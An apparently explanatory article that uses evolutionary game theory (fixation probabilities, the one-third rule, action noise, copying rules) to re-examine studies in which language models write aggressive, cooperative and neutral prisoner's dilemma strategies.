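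In *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (2004), Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues proposed a definition of stability that takes this into account. A resident type is stable in a population of size N if a lone newcomer of any other type both

- earns less than the residents, and
- takes over with a probability below 1/N.

Aggression isn't stable, because a lone cooperator earns less than the aggressors but takes over slightly more often than the definition allows. Cooperation is stable against aggression, because a lone aggressor earns 2.09 to the cooperators' 2.87 and takes over only 2.8% of the time.

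The lone cooperator's margin is very thin, though. Mixing the neutral strategies in with the cooperative ones slightly raises what aggressors earn, and a lone non-aggressive player's chance of taking over the population then drops to 8.0%, just below the baseline. With only 25 strategies for each attitude, we can't tell from this example whether aggression is stable in groups of twelve.

The game that Nowak and colleagues mainly discuss, tit-for-tat against constant defection, gives a much clearer result. In matches of 1,000 rounds, eleven constant defectors outscore a lone tit-for-tat player by only about a thousandth of a point per round. The formula gives the tit-for-tat player a 23% chance of taking over, almost three times the baseline. So a single reciprocating player can bring cooperation to a small population of defectors, even if selection doesn't favor it at the start and it has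 no cluster of fellow cooperators.

Whether a type is stable can also change with population size. In another example by Nowak and colleagues, two types are both stable by the usual definition. Under the new definition, only one is stable in populations of up to 12, both are in populations of 13 to 52, and only the other is in populations of 53 or more. In *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations*, Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues count eight ways selection can act on two types in a finite population, but only three in an infinite one. We therefore need to know the number of players, as well as the payoffs, to tell whether a language model's aggressive strategies are stable.

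### The one-third rule

Nowak and colleagues also found a simple test of a lone newcomer's chances in games where each type is the best reply to itself, as in the ChatGPT-4o example. In a large population, the newcomer's type earns more than the residents only when its share of the population exceeds some threshold x*. If x* is below one third and selection is weak, a lone newcomer's chance of taking over is higher than the neutral baseline.

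Let a be what newcomers earn against each other, b what a newcomer earns against a resident, c what a resident earns against a newcomer and d what residents earn against each other. The threshold is then

x* = (d − b) / (a − b − c + d).

For cooperators entering an aggressive population, the two strategies earn equal payoffs when the cooperators' share is (1.81 − 1.55) / (3.00 − 1.55 − 2.09 + 1.81), or 22%. This is below one third, so selection favours them under the one-third rule.

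Traulsen and Hauert explain that the number is one third because, over the course of an invasion, newcomers meet their own type in about a third of their encounters and residents in the rest. One can therefore compare the two types' payoffs in a population with that mix. Here the cooperator would earn (3.00 + 2 × 1.55)/3 = 2.03 and the aggressor (2.09 + 2 × 1.81)/3 = 1.90.

"Weak selection" means that the game has only a small effect on who gets copied. Researchers usually write fitness as 1 − w + wπ, where π is the average payoff and w is the selection intensity, between 0 and 1. At w = 0 everyone has the same fitness, and at w = 1 fitness is the payoff. Traulsen and Hauert give the condition for the one-third rule as Nw much smaller than 1. The language-model studies use the payoff itself as fitness, so w is 1 and Nw is 12, far outside that range.

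The rule also assumes a large population, but Nowak and colleagues give a version for any N. Under weak selection, a lone newcomer beats the baseline if

a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) > c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4).

For twelve players, the left side is 65.65 and the right side is 63.37, so the cooperator passes again. It would fail in a group of six, where the sides are 29.05 and 29.11. In very small groups, each point a cooperator gives an opponent helps a sizeable part of the competition.

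The one-third rule holds under many different copying rules, so it appears often in the literature. But it can mislead when selection is strong, because the criterion for stability in a finite population then becomes the same as in an infinite one, according to *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014), a review of the field. In a large enough population, the lone cooperator would therefore do worse than the baseline even though its threshold is still 22%. Since the exact formula is available, there is little reason to rely on the rule for a group of twelve.

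### Three types

The language-model studies have three attitudes, and twelve players can divide among them in 91 ways. With three types, the population can change in up to six directions, since a copy of any type can replace a player of either other type. The two-type formula does not apply because it works only when the population moves up and down a single line.

The idea behind it still does. For each population mix s, let φ(s) be the probability that aggression takes over. Then

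φ(s) = Σ P(s → s′) φ(s′),

where the sum runs over all the mixes s′ that could follow, including s itself, and P(s → s′) is the chance of moving there. The values for the three single-type populations are known, namely 1 for all aggressive and 0 for the other two. This leaves 88 linear equations with 88 unknowns.

At 4:4:4, for example, each aggressor scores 22.83 points under ChatGPT-4o's payoffs, each cooperator 27.16 and each neutral player 27.13. The chance of copying an aggressor is therefore 29.6%, and the chance for each of the other two attitudes is about 35.2%. The copy is equally likely to replace any of the three types. An aggressor therefore replaces a cooperator with probability 9.9%, and a cooperator replaces an aggressor with probability 11.7%. The probabilities of the other moves are calculated the same way, and all the moves from 4:4:4 together make up one of the 88 equations.

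A laptop can solve the full set of equations in a fraction of a second, which gives the answer for every starting mix. Simulating 100 or 500 populations takes longer, covers only the starting mixes the researchers chose and adds simulation error. The number of equations grows quickly with population size, which makes approximations more useful. *Fixation probabilities for multi-allele Moran dynamics with weak selection* (2026) develops one for any number of types, but it works only when payoffs affect reproduction much less than they do in these studies.

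The equations don't quite reproduce the simulations, because they use the average payoff as if players earned it every time. Attitude-agents redraw their strategies, so one repetition may include several effective aggressive strategies and the next may include several poor ones. The chance of copying an aggressor depends on a ratio of payoffs, and the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages.

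Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, ran Moran processes for pairs drawn from 164 strategies, with populations of 2 to 14. The two-type formula matched their simulations perfectly for strategies that always respond the same way to the same history, but it did not match well for strategies that use random numbers.

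The problem should be smaller for attitude-agents in a group of twelve, because every copying decision depends on 66 matches and much of the luck averages out. Researchers could also remove it almost entirely by drawing strategies many times for each of the 88 mixed populations, averaging the resulting chances of copying each attitude, and putting these averages into the equations. They would still have to simulate single repetitions, but not whole runs.

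### Checking the published results

Solving the 88 equations requires a program, but the two-type formula can approximate the answer. Cooperative and neutral strategies earn almost the same, so the split between them hardly affects aggression, and we can treat them as a single type with averaged payoffs. The table compares the formula's results with the published shares of runs that ended with only aggressive players, under the Default prompt and without action noise.

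| Model | Aggressors at the start | Calculated | Published | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 4 of 12 | 21% | 14% | 100 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 8 of 12 | 61% | 66% | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 12 | 1.7% | 2% | 500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 of 12 | 12.7% | 12% | 500 |
| Qwen3-Max | 4 of 12 | 1.0% | 1% | 500 |

The ChatGPT-4o results come from Willis and colleagues, and the others come from Zúñiga Bolívar's two studies. The payoff table for Claude has no row for the neutral attitude, so the calculation uses the cooperative row for both attitudes.

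The calculation agrees closely with the results based on 500 runs. It differs from the two results based on 100 runs by seven and five percentage points, in opposite directions, but chance can produce differences that large in so few runs. One of the published figures for ChatGPT-4o must be wrong, because the three equilibrium shares for the population with eight aggressors are 66%, 19% and 17%, which add up to 102%. Rounding can't explain the excess, since shares of exactly 100 runs are whole percentages.

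By the calculation, aggression has a disadvantage at eight aggressors (61% against a baseline of 67%), nine (72% against 75%) and ten (82.5% against 83.3%). It has an advantage only at eleven, where it exceeds the baseline by about a third of a percentage point. This corrects the interpretation of Willis and colleagues, who noticed that the 66% matched the aggressors' starting share of two thirds and concluded that aggression had neither an advantage nor a disadvantage at that mix. They expected it to gain an advantage if the others started with less than a third of the population.

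### Adding points and multiplying them

The fixation probability depends only on the ratios gᵢ/fᵢ, so multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change it. Researchers can therefore use either a player's total payoff over 1,000 rounds or its average per round.

Adding the same number of points to every payoff changes the result. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma paid 10, 8, 6 and 5 points instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The differences between payoffs stay the same, so a player would have the same reasons to cooperate or defect, and game theorists would regard it as the same game. But with four aggressors, a cooperator would earn 7.47 a round and an aggressor 7.01, so the ratio of their payoffs falls from 1.23 to 1.07. The aggressors' chance of taking over rises from 18.5% to 27.9%, much closer to the neutral 33.3%. With one aggressor, it rises from 2.8% to 6.0%.

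Adding points thus weakens selection. Five extra points have the same effect as lowering the selection intensity w from 1 to 1/6 in the formula 1 − w + wπ, because 5/6 + π/6 equals (5 + π)/6 and the common factor of 1/6 cancels. If researchers kept adding points, all the fixation probabilities would approach the starting shares.

In biology, the extra points can stand for the offspring an animal would have regardless of the game, but they have no obvious equivalent when people copy each other's assistants. A score of zero has no natural meaning there, yet where zero is set affects how strongly users respond to a given difference in score. Defining fitness so that it grows exponentially with payoff avoids this problem. As *The mechanics of stochastic slowdown in evolutionary games* (2012) points out, the ratio of two strategies' fitness then depends only on the difference between their payoffs.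 Adding the same number of points to every payoff would therefore change nothing, although multiplying the payoffs still would. No definition is obviously correct, so a figure such as 18.5% depends on the scale of points as well as the strategies. The studies by Willis and colleagues in 2025 and by Zúñiga Bolívar all use 5, 3, 1 and 0, so at least the scale doesn't distort comparisons between them.

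### How much is left to chance

Luck has a large influence on a group of twelve because each replacement can shift the mix by more than eight percentage points. With four aggressors and eight cooperators, the cooperators earn 23% more, but the next change removes an aggressor only 55% of the time and adds one the other 45%. A series of lucky copies can carry the aggressors past the threshold where they start to earn more than the cooperators, and they win almost one run in five.

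A type can take over the population even if it earns less at every possible mix. Claude Sonnet 4.6's cooperative strategies earn at least 50% more than its aggressive ones, however many players are aggressive. When eight of the twelve players started out aggressive, 12% of the runs in Zúñiga Bolívar's study still ended with only aggressive players. The aggressive type needed to replace only four more players, and sometimes this happened by chance before the cooperative players' higher payoffs could shift the population their way.

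Chance matters less in larger populations. With ChatGPT-4o's payoffs, the probability that aggression takes over is 18.5% when four of twelve players start as aggressors, but about 0.02% when the same share, 40 of 120, do. Some large populations may not reach fixation in any reasonable time. *Discrete Event Population Updates* (2026), which applies the Moran process to people who switch between queues, describes ten runs with 10,000 members, half of each type at the start. After 50,000 repetitions, neither type had taken over in any run, and the mix had settled close to the equilibrium that the equations for an infinite population predict.

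## How the starting mix and action noise change the outcome

The calculations so far mostly started with four players of each attitude and assumed that every player makes exactly the moves its strategy specifies. Willis and colleagues also started populations with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral players, to see whether a mostly aggressive group can recover. They repeated both starting mixes with action noise, where each move has a 10% chance of turning into its opposite. Zúñiga Bolívar used the same four conditions in both 2026 studies, with 500 runs of each.

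The table gives the main results as percentages of runs. Every row uses the Default prompt except the last.

| Model | All aggressive, from 4:4:4 | All cooperative, from 4:4:4 | All cooperative, from 4:4:4 with noise | All aggressive, from 8:2:2 | All aggressive, from 8:2:2 with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Neutral baseline* | 33 | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 14 | 53 | 42 | 66 | 59 |
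| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 49 | 37 | 36 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 49 | 40 | 12 | 60 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 53 | 46 | 22 | 52 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 47 | 29 | 37 | 75 |
| Qwen3-Max | 1 | 46 | 28 | 19 | 77 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 49 | 35 | 17 | 59 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8 | 49 | 35 | 45 | 72 |
| GLM-5.1 (Prose) | 21 | 37 | 30 | 70 | 80 |

The May study also tested two Gemini models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's Default results from the balanced mix resemble ChatGPT-4o's, with 14% of runs ending all aggressive. Under the Prose prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash's results are close to GLM-5.1's. Starting from 8:2:2, aggressive agents took over in 65% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's runs without noise and 77% with it.

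### Starting with an aggressive majority

Aggression takes over more often from 8:2:2 than from 4:4:4 in every row. That would happen even if payoffs made no difference, so it is more useful to compare the 8:2:2 results with the 67% baseline expected in that case. Without noise, only GLM-5.1 with the Prose prompt exceeded this baseline, out of 30 combinations of model and prompt style tested across the three studies. The lowest rate was 12%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6's Default strategies.

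Even GLM's 70% is weak evidence that aggression had an advantage. A share estimated from 500 runs is typically off by about two percentage points, and the two-type formula gives 65% for GLM's payoffs when neutral players are counted as cooperative. The true figure could easily be at the baseline or slightly below.

ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies won less than half as often as expected by chance from a 4:4:4 mix, but almost exactly as often as expected from 8:2:2. Some of this improvement would occur even if being in the majority didn't raise aggression's payoffs, because a larger starting group has fewer opponents to replace. For example, if cooperators always earned 23% more than aggressors, whatever the mix, aggression would take over in 12% of runs from four aggressors and 39% from eight. Those rates are about a third of the baseline in the first case and more than half in the second.

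The next table shows the payoffs in four libraries without noise, so we can check whether a majority helps. A cooperator's lead is how much more it earns than an aggressor in a group of twelve.

| Library | Aggressive against aggressive | Cooperative against aggressive | Cooperator's lead with 4 aggressors | Cooperator's lead with 8 aggressors | All aggressive, from 8:2:2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
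| GLM-5.1, Prose | 1.54 | 1.17 | 20% | −4% | 70% |
| ChatGPT-4o, Default | 1.81 | 1.55 | 23% | 2% | 66% |
| Qwen3-Max, Default | 1.00 | 1.00 | 127% | 54% | 19% |
| Kimi K2.5, Default | 1.07 | 1.88 | 56% | 60% | 17% |

In the first two libraries, aggressive strategies earn clearly more against each other than cooperative strategies earn against them. Adding aggressors therefore hurts the cooperators more than the aggressors, and the cooperators lose their lead. GLM's cooperative strategies do especially badly, earning 1.17 points a round against aggressive opponents, which earn 2.12.

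Qwen3-Max's aggressors are also a best reply to themselves, but only by a thousandth of a point. When eight of the twelve players are aggressive, each of the other four meets three opponents it can cooperate with and earns 3 points a round against them, which is enough to put it 54% ahead of the aggressors. So a type can be evolutionarily stable and still do badly when it makes up two-thirds of the population.

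Kimi K2.5's aggressors do worse as they become more common. They earn 1.88 against cooperators but only 1.07 against each other, when both mostly defect. In matches between an aggressor and a cooperator, the cooperator also earns 1.88, and each side cooperates in about 29% of rounds. At that rate of cooperation, payoffs this high are only possible if the two sides almost never cooperate in the same round, so many of these pairs probably ended up taking turns exploiting each other.

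A model can behave very differently under different prompts. With a starting mix of 8:2:2, Kimi's aggressive takeover rises from 17% under the Default prompt to 57% under Prose, where its cooperative strategies earn only 1.37 against aggressors. Any claim that Kimi resists an aggressive majority should therefore name the prompt.

### What one flipped move does

Willis and colleagues included noise to represent mistakes in carrying out a decision, which tit-for-tat handles badly. In the table below, C is cooperation and D is defection, and player 1's move is listed first. Player 1 means to cooperate in round 2, but noise flips the move to defection.

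| Round | Two tit-for-tat players | Player 2 is generous | Player 1 is contrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| 2 | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| 3 | C, D | C, C | C, D |
| 4 | D, C | C, C | C, C |
| 5 | C, D | C, C | C, C |

In the first pair, player 2 retaliates in round 3 while player 1 copies player 2's earlier cooperation. In round 4 they swap roles. Each player keeps punishing the other for the last punishment, so both average 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

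Another mistake may end the feud or make it worse. If noise flips the move of the player about to defect, both cooperate and the feud ends. If it flips the move of the player about to cooperate, both defect, and they keep defecting until the next mistake. Over a long match, the two players spend a quarter of the rounds in each of the four possible combinations, which gives them (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round. This average doesn't depend on how common mistakes are, but the pair takes longer to reach it when mistakes are rarer. At a 10% rate, noise flips at least one of the two moves in 19% of rounds, so a 1,000-round match is long enough.

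Two standard repairs modify tit-for-tat. A *generous* player sometimes ignores a defection, and if it ignores the accidental one, the feud never starts. A *contrite* player accepts punishment for its own mistake, so it keeps cooperating in round 4 even though the other player has just defected. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generosity is very effective when the other players haven't adapted to noise, but that contrition works even better when they have, because it restores cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation.

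Wu and Axelrod also looked at a strategy called Pavlov, which changes its move after a low payoff and otherwise repeats it. Two Pavlov players recover from a mistake in two rounds, after one round of mutual defection. But against a constant defector, Pavlov cooperates every other round and gets exploited each time. They concluded that it isn't robust.

Generosity has a similar drawback. The table shows the average points per round at 10% noise for tit-for-tat and for a generous version that ignores a third of defections.

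| | Against a copy of itself | Against constant defection | What constant defection earns from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 2.74 | 0.94 | 2.54 |

Generosity recovers most of the payoff that two players willing to cooperate lose to noise. Such a pair could earn at most 2.89, by trying to cooperate in every round. But generosity also raises a constant defector's earnings by almost one point, while two constant defectors earn only 1.29 from each other. Forgiving strategies can therefore make a population more cooperative when few of its members are aggressive, but easier for aggressive players to take over when many are.

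Under the Default prompt with noise, ChatGPT-4o's cooperative strategies earned 2.62 against each other, which is more than tit-for-tat earns against itself but less than the generous version does. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's earned 2.07, less than either. Willis and colleagues noticed that Claude's strategies often compared their own running total with the opponent's, which may explain the low payoff. An accidental defection puts the opponent 5 points ahead, and a strategy that treats any deficit as exploitation will then retaliate.

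A 10% error rate is also high. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) simulates the evolution of simple reciprocal strategies, and in some games the populations lost part of the benefit of cooperation once noise reached around 1%. A program would rarely make the wrong move by itself, so mistakes this frequent would have to come from outside it, such as from failed requests or garbled messages.

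Models that choose each move during the game may be less consistent. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compares their play in ten-round games with the closest standard rule, and finds that Grok 4.20 departs from that rule in 7% of rounds and GPT-5.4 Nano in 21%. The paper treats these departures as execution errors. That probably overstates the error rate, since a model may have deliberately followed a rule that isn't one of the standard ones.

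### How much noise changes the results

In the two 2026 studies, noise raised aggressive takeover from the balanced mix in all 24 combinations of model and prompt style. This is the most consistent result in either study. Zúñiga Bolívar summarises the effect with a measure called *noise sensitivity*, which looks at cooperation instead:

noise sensitivity = P_C without noise − P_C with noise

Both shares come from the balanced mix. A positive value means that fewer runs ended all cooperative with noise than without it. The table gives the values in percentage points, including those that the May study calculated from the 2025 results.

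| Model | Default | Prose | Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 11 | −3 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12 | 9 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 12 | −1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 19 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 14 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 7 | 11 | 28 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18 | 18 | 8 |
| Qwen3-Max | 18 | 11 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 14 | 9 | 8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 7 | 13 |

The values run from −3 to 28, and 28 of the 30 are positive. The two negative values are too small to distinguish from zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro's Default strategies also appeared to become more cooperative with noise in 100 runs, but with 500 runs the value was +6. An average over prompts can hide large differences between them. GPT-5.4 Mini's Refine strategies have the largest drop, from 70% to 42%, while its Default strategies are among the least sensitive to noise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a lower average than Claude 3.5 Sonnet,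 but the difference could be due to chance.

Noise sensitivity can also miss a large rise in aggression, because it ignores what happens to the neutral attitude. For ChatGPT-4o's Prose strategies, noise raised all-aggressive outcomes from 13% to 23% at the expense of the neutral attitude, while all-cooperative outcomes rose slightly, from 38% to 41%. DeepSeek and Qwen both have a noise sensitivity of 18 under Default, yet aggressive takeover rose by 33 points for DeepSeek and 43 for Qwen. Since cooperative and neutral strategies play almost identically, the change in P_A would be a more useful measure.

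Part of the rise in aggression comes from weaker selection and has little to do with aggressive strategies doing well. Flipped moves bring payoffs closer together by disrupting some rounds of mutual cooperation and some of mutual defection. This weakens selection, much as adding points to every payoff does, so a type that was losing badly wins more often, at a rate closer to its baseline.

This explains an odd result in the 2025 study. Without noise, aggression was the best reply to itself for both models under the Default prompt. With noise, cooperative strategies earned at least as much as aggressive ones against every type of opponent, for both models and all three prompts. By that standard, noise made aggression a worse choice, yet aggression generally took over more often than it did without noise. Cooperative strategies were still ahead, but by much less, and in a group of twelve a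 small lead often isn't enough to prevent a takeover.

ChatGPT-4o's Default strategies are an exception, but the same explanation applies. From a starting mix of 8:2:2, aggression was already close to its baseline, so weaker selection could do little to raise its share. Aggression also lost its advantage in a mostly aggressive population, where aggressors now earned 1.52 against each other while cooperators earned 1.69. The formula predicts that aggressive takeover falls from 61% to 52%, and the published share fell from 66% to 59%.

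However, weaker selection can only raise aggression to its baseline. With noise, aggression exceeded the 67% baseline for the 8:2:2 mix in two of the twelve combinations in the May study and six of the twelve in the August study. From the balanced mix, where the baseline is 33%, it reached 40% or more for DeepSeek under Default and Prose, Qwen under Default, and GLM under Prose. In those cases, aggressive strategies must have earned more than the others in at least some mixes.

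### Does noise hide aggression?

Willis and colleagues suggest that noise can hide aggression. In a game without mistakes, an opponent who suddenly defects after a long run of cooperation did so on purpose. With noise, the defection may have been an accident, so the other player has less reason to retaliate, and a player who defects only occasionally might go unpunished.

If this were the main cause, aggressive strategies should earn more from cooperative ones when there is noise. We can check this with the payoff tables from the 2025 study. Each cell shows the average points per round, first without noise and then with it.

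| Library | Aggressive against aggressive | Aggressive against cooperative | Cooperative against aggressive | Cooperative against cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, Default | 1.81 → 1.52 | 2.09 → 2.17 | 1.55 → 1.69 | 3.00 → 2.62 |
| ChatGPT-4o, Refine | 2.20 → 2.18 | 2.57 → 2.47 | 2.53 → 2.37 | 2.99 → 2.61 |
| ChatGPT-4o, Prose | 1.65 → 1.93 | 2.29 → 2.53 | 2.08 → 2.09 | 2.82 → 2.74 |
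| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Default | 1.56 → 1.51 | 1.42 → 1.45 | 1.41 → 1.53 | 2.99 → 2.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Refine | 1.87 → 1.95 | 2.18 → 2.02 | 2.10 → 1.98 | 2.86 → 2.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Prose | 1.64 → 2.19 | 2.24 → 2.42 | 2.02 → 2.19 | 2.64 → 2.51 |

Under Default and Refine, aggressive strategies gained almost nothing from cooperative ones and lost in two of the four cases. The biggest change, shown in the last column, is that cooperative strategies stopped cooperating reliably with each other.

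For Claude's Default strategies, the two-type formula gives aggression a 5% chance of taking over from the balanced mix without noise and a 14% chance with it. If noise changed only what the cooperative and neutral strategies earn among themselves, the chance would be 15%. So retaliation after accidental defections is enough to explain the whole increase, even without masking.

The Prose strategies fit the masking explanation better. Cooperative strategies still did fairly well against each other, while aggressive ones gained 0.24 points against them for ChatGPT-4o and 0.18 for Claude. For ChatGPT-4o, the formula gives a rise in aggressive takeover from 12% to 26%. Losses among cooperative and neutral strategies alone would produce only 3 of those 14 percentage points, and gains by the aggressive strategies account for most of the rest. But some of those gains came from matches between aggressive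 strategies, where there was no cooperative opponent to fool. For Claude, cooperative strategies gained about as much from their matches with aggressive ones as the aggressive ones did, so there was less fighting and hardly any extra exploitation.

Evidence from live play also gives reason to doubt that models excuse an opponent's occasional defection. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) compares agents' intended moves under noise with a library of known strategies. Without messages, one of the personas in the experiment played like the harsher versions of tit-for-tat, and it returned to cooperation after a round of mutual defection only 9% of the time. With messages, this rose to 22%. The messages gave information about an agent's next moves, so its partner could attribute an occasional defection to noise. Noise alone therefore didn't make these agents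 lenient. The strategies in the evolutionary studies can't send messages, so they are in the same position as the agents that played without them.

### Different strategies for noisy games

Flipped moves may not explain all of these changes, because the 2026 studies didn't run the same strategies with and without noise. Zúñiga Bolívar's August paper reports 1,800 strategies for four models and three prompt styles. Seventy-five strategies for each combination of model and prompt style account for 900 of these. The other 900 are "noise-aware" variants, which the models wrote separately for the noisy games. The correction note in the May study also mentions noise-aware libraries that had to be regenerated.

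The 2025 paper doesn't say which strategies it used in the noisy games. Both later studies built on its code and say they changed only the translation step in its protocol, so the 2025 paper probably had separate libraries too.

Noise sensitivity therefore reflects both the moves that noise flips and the different set of strategies that the model has written. The second set would differ somewhat even if the prompt were identical, because a model doesn't write the same 25 strategies twice. Telling the model about noise can also change its approach, for example by making its cooperative strategies more forgiving.

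This is the right comparison for some purposes. Someone who deploys an assistant on an unreliable network would probably mention the problem in the prompt, and would care about the combined effect of the flipped moves and the prompt's mention of them. But the studies also draw conclusions about noise itself, such as that it is a universal threat to cooperation. Supporting those conclusions requires measuring the effect of flipped moves alone.

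Noise made a large difference for Qwen3-Max's Default strategies. From the balanced mix, aggression took over in 1% of runs without noise, the lowest figure in the August study, and in 44% with noise, the highest. From 8:2:2, noise raised the share from 19% to 77%.

Qwen's original library is simple enough that we can estimate how much of this comes from flipped moves. Its aggressive strategies always defect, and its cooperative and neutral ones play like tit-for-tat. With the noisy payoffs of those two strategies, the formula gives aggression a 17% chance from the balanced mix and 54% from 8:2:2. Flipped moves would therefore have a large effect, but they would leave aggression well below its baseline in both mixes.

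The cooperative programs might be less forgiving than tit-for-tat. Without noise, a strategy that defects forever after the first defection would have produced the same payoffs in Qwen's tournament. With noise, such players would soon always defect, like the aggressive ones. Everyone would then earn about the same, and aggression would take over at its baseline rates of 33% and 67%. Those rates are well below 44% and 77%, so the new strategies probably account for much of the change.

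The August paper reports payoffs only for games without noise, so it doesn't show how the noise-aware strategies play. Qwen may plausibly have responded to the mention of mistakes by writing generous strategies. If its cooperative and neutral strategies ignored a third of defections, and its aggressive ones still always defected, aggression would take over in 46% of runs from the balanced mix and 83% from 8:2:2, fairly close to the published results. In that case Willis and colleagues would be partly right about masking, since the possibility of accidents would have led the model to tolerate real aggression, but the model would have built in that tolerance when it wrote the strategies, before any matches were played.

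Researchers could test this by also running the original library with noise and the noise-aware library without it. Zúñiga Bolívar has published the strategies from the August study, so this wouldn't require new calls to a model. If this guess is right about how generous Qwen's noise-aware strategies are, aggression should take over in about 32% of balanced runs even without noise, compared with 1% for the original library.

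## How the copying rule, population size and group size change the winner

The calculations so far have mostly used the Moran process, with twelve players who meet in pairs. Other studies use different copying rules, larger populations, or games that many players play together. Each choice rests on an assumption about how people would pick their AI assistants, and some change which type wins.

### Users who compare payoffs

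In pairwise imitation, a random player looks at another random player and decides whether to copy it. The player switches with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(π_other − π_own))),

where π_own and π_other are the two payoffs and β is the selection intensity. If β is 1, a player copies someone who earns 1 point more 73% of the time, and someone who earns 1 point less 27% of the time. If both earn the same, the player switches half the time. At β = 0 payoffs make no difference, and at a very high β players almost always copy anyone who does better and ignore anyone who does worse.

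This rule suits users who compare notes about their assistants, because a user can hear about someone else's setup and keep their own. The fixation formula from the Moran process needs only one change. If each aggressor earns fᵢ and each cooperator gᵢ when there are i aggressors, the ratio of losing an aggressor to gaining one becomes

rᵢ = e^(−β(fᵢ − gᵢ))

instead of gᵢ/fᵢ. With two types, the Moran process therefore gives the same fixation probabilities as pairwise imitation with β = 1 between players who compare the logarithms of their payoffs. In other words, the Moran process responds to percentage differences in payoff, and pairwise imitation responds to differences in points.

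The table applies both rules to the aggressive and cooperative strategies that ChatGPT-4o wrote under the Default prompt, in a population of twelve.

| Copying rule | Aggression takes over from 4 aggressors | From 8 aggressors |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral baseline | 33% | 67% |
| Pairwise imitation, β = 0.1, average payoffs | 29% | 64% |
| Moran process | 19% | 58% |
| Pairwise imitation, β = 1, average payoffs | 9% | 52% |
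| Pairwise imitation, β = 1, summed payoffs | under 0.001% | 36% |

The last two rows use the same strategies, rule and β, and differ only in whether a player's payoff is the average or the sum over its eleven opponents. Summing makes every payoff difference eleven times as large, which reduces a one-in-twelve chance to less than one in a million. So knowing that a study used β = 1 means little without the units of the payoffs.

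Stronger selection sometimes helps the aggressors. When the population starts with nine of them, they earn slightly more than the cooperators, and their chance of taking over rises from 70% under the Moran process to 78% under pairwise imitation with summed payoffs.

### When new types arrive rarely

A fixation probability depends on the starting mix, which researchers have to choose. They can avoid this choice by letting new types keep entering, but so rarely that each one takes over or dies out before the next arrives. The population then almost always has a single type, and researchers only need to work out which one.

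Suppose there are K types, and each type that is currently absent is equally likely to supply the next newcomer. A population of type B then turns into a population of type A with probability

P(B → A) = ρ(B → A) / (K − 1)

at each arrival, where ρ(B → A) is the fixation probability of one A player among B players. These probabilities define a chain of jumps between single-type populations. A type's stationary mass is the share of time the chain spends in its population in the long run.

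With ChatGPT-4o's payoffs and the Moran process, one aggressor takes over eleven cooperators 2.8% of the time, and one cooperator takes over eleven aggressors 8.6% of the time. The aggressive population's stationary mass is therefore 2.8/(2.8 + 8.6), or 25%. Replacing the Moran process with pairwise imitation, with β = 1 and average payoffs, lowers it to 6%.

Applied to deployment, the approximation assumes that the market settles on one kind of assistant before anyone tries another. Real users choose among several models at once. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* cites evidence that the approximation also works when newcomers arrive somewhat more often, but it may still not hold for a market where several models compete steadily.

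The alpha-Rank method ranks game-playing agents by their stationary mass in a chain of this kind. It usually sets the selection intensity β so high that even a tiny payoff advantage determines which agent takes over. Researchers then don't have to pick a realistic β, but they have to assume that users notice and act on every difference in payoff.

Tit-for-tat against constant defection shows the problems that the choice of β can cause. A lone tit-for-tat player in a group of twelve trails the defectors by only about a thousandth of a point per round. With pairwise imitation and average payoffs, its chance of taking over is 25% at β = 1 and 47% at β = 100, but the small disadvantage reduces it to 0.1% at β = 5,000. If β were unlimited, neither type could replace the other, so the chain would have no unique long-run distribution unless the method added a rule to break the deadlock.

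Rounding can also cause this by accident. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* found that ordinary computer arithmetic rounded very small fixation probabilities to zero and gave a wrong stationary mass without any warning. The researchers repeated their calculations with 200 digits of precision.

### Very large populations

In a very large population, lucky and unlucky replacements average out. Replicator dynamics describes this case with an equation instead of a random process:

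dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄).

Here xᵢ is the share of type i, fᵢ is its payoff in the current mix, and f̄ is the population's average payoff. A type's share grows when its payoff is above average and shrinks when it is below. The equation assumes that users meet at random and that there are enough of them for chance not to affect the result.

In a very large population using ChatGPT-4o's aggressive and cooperative strategies, the share of aggressors falls when it is below 78% and rises when it is above, so starting shares of one third and two thirds both lead to full cooperation. In a population of twelve, the Moran process gives aggression a 19% chance of taking over from a one-third share and a 58% chance from a two-thirds share. A prediction made for millions of users can therefore be badly wrong for a population this small.

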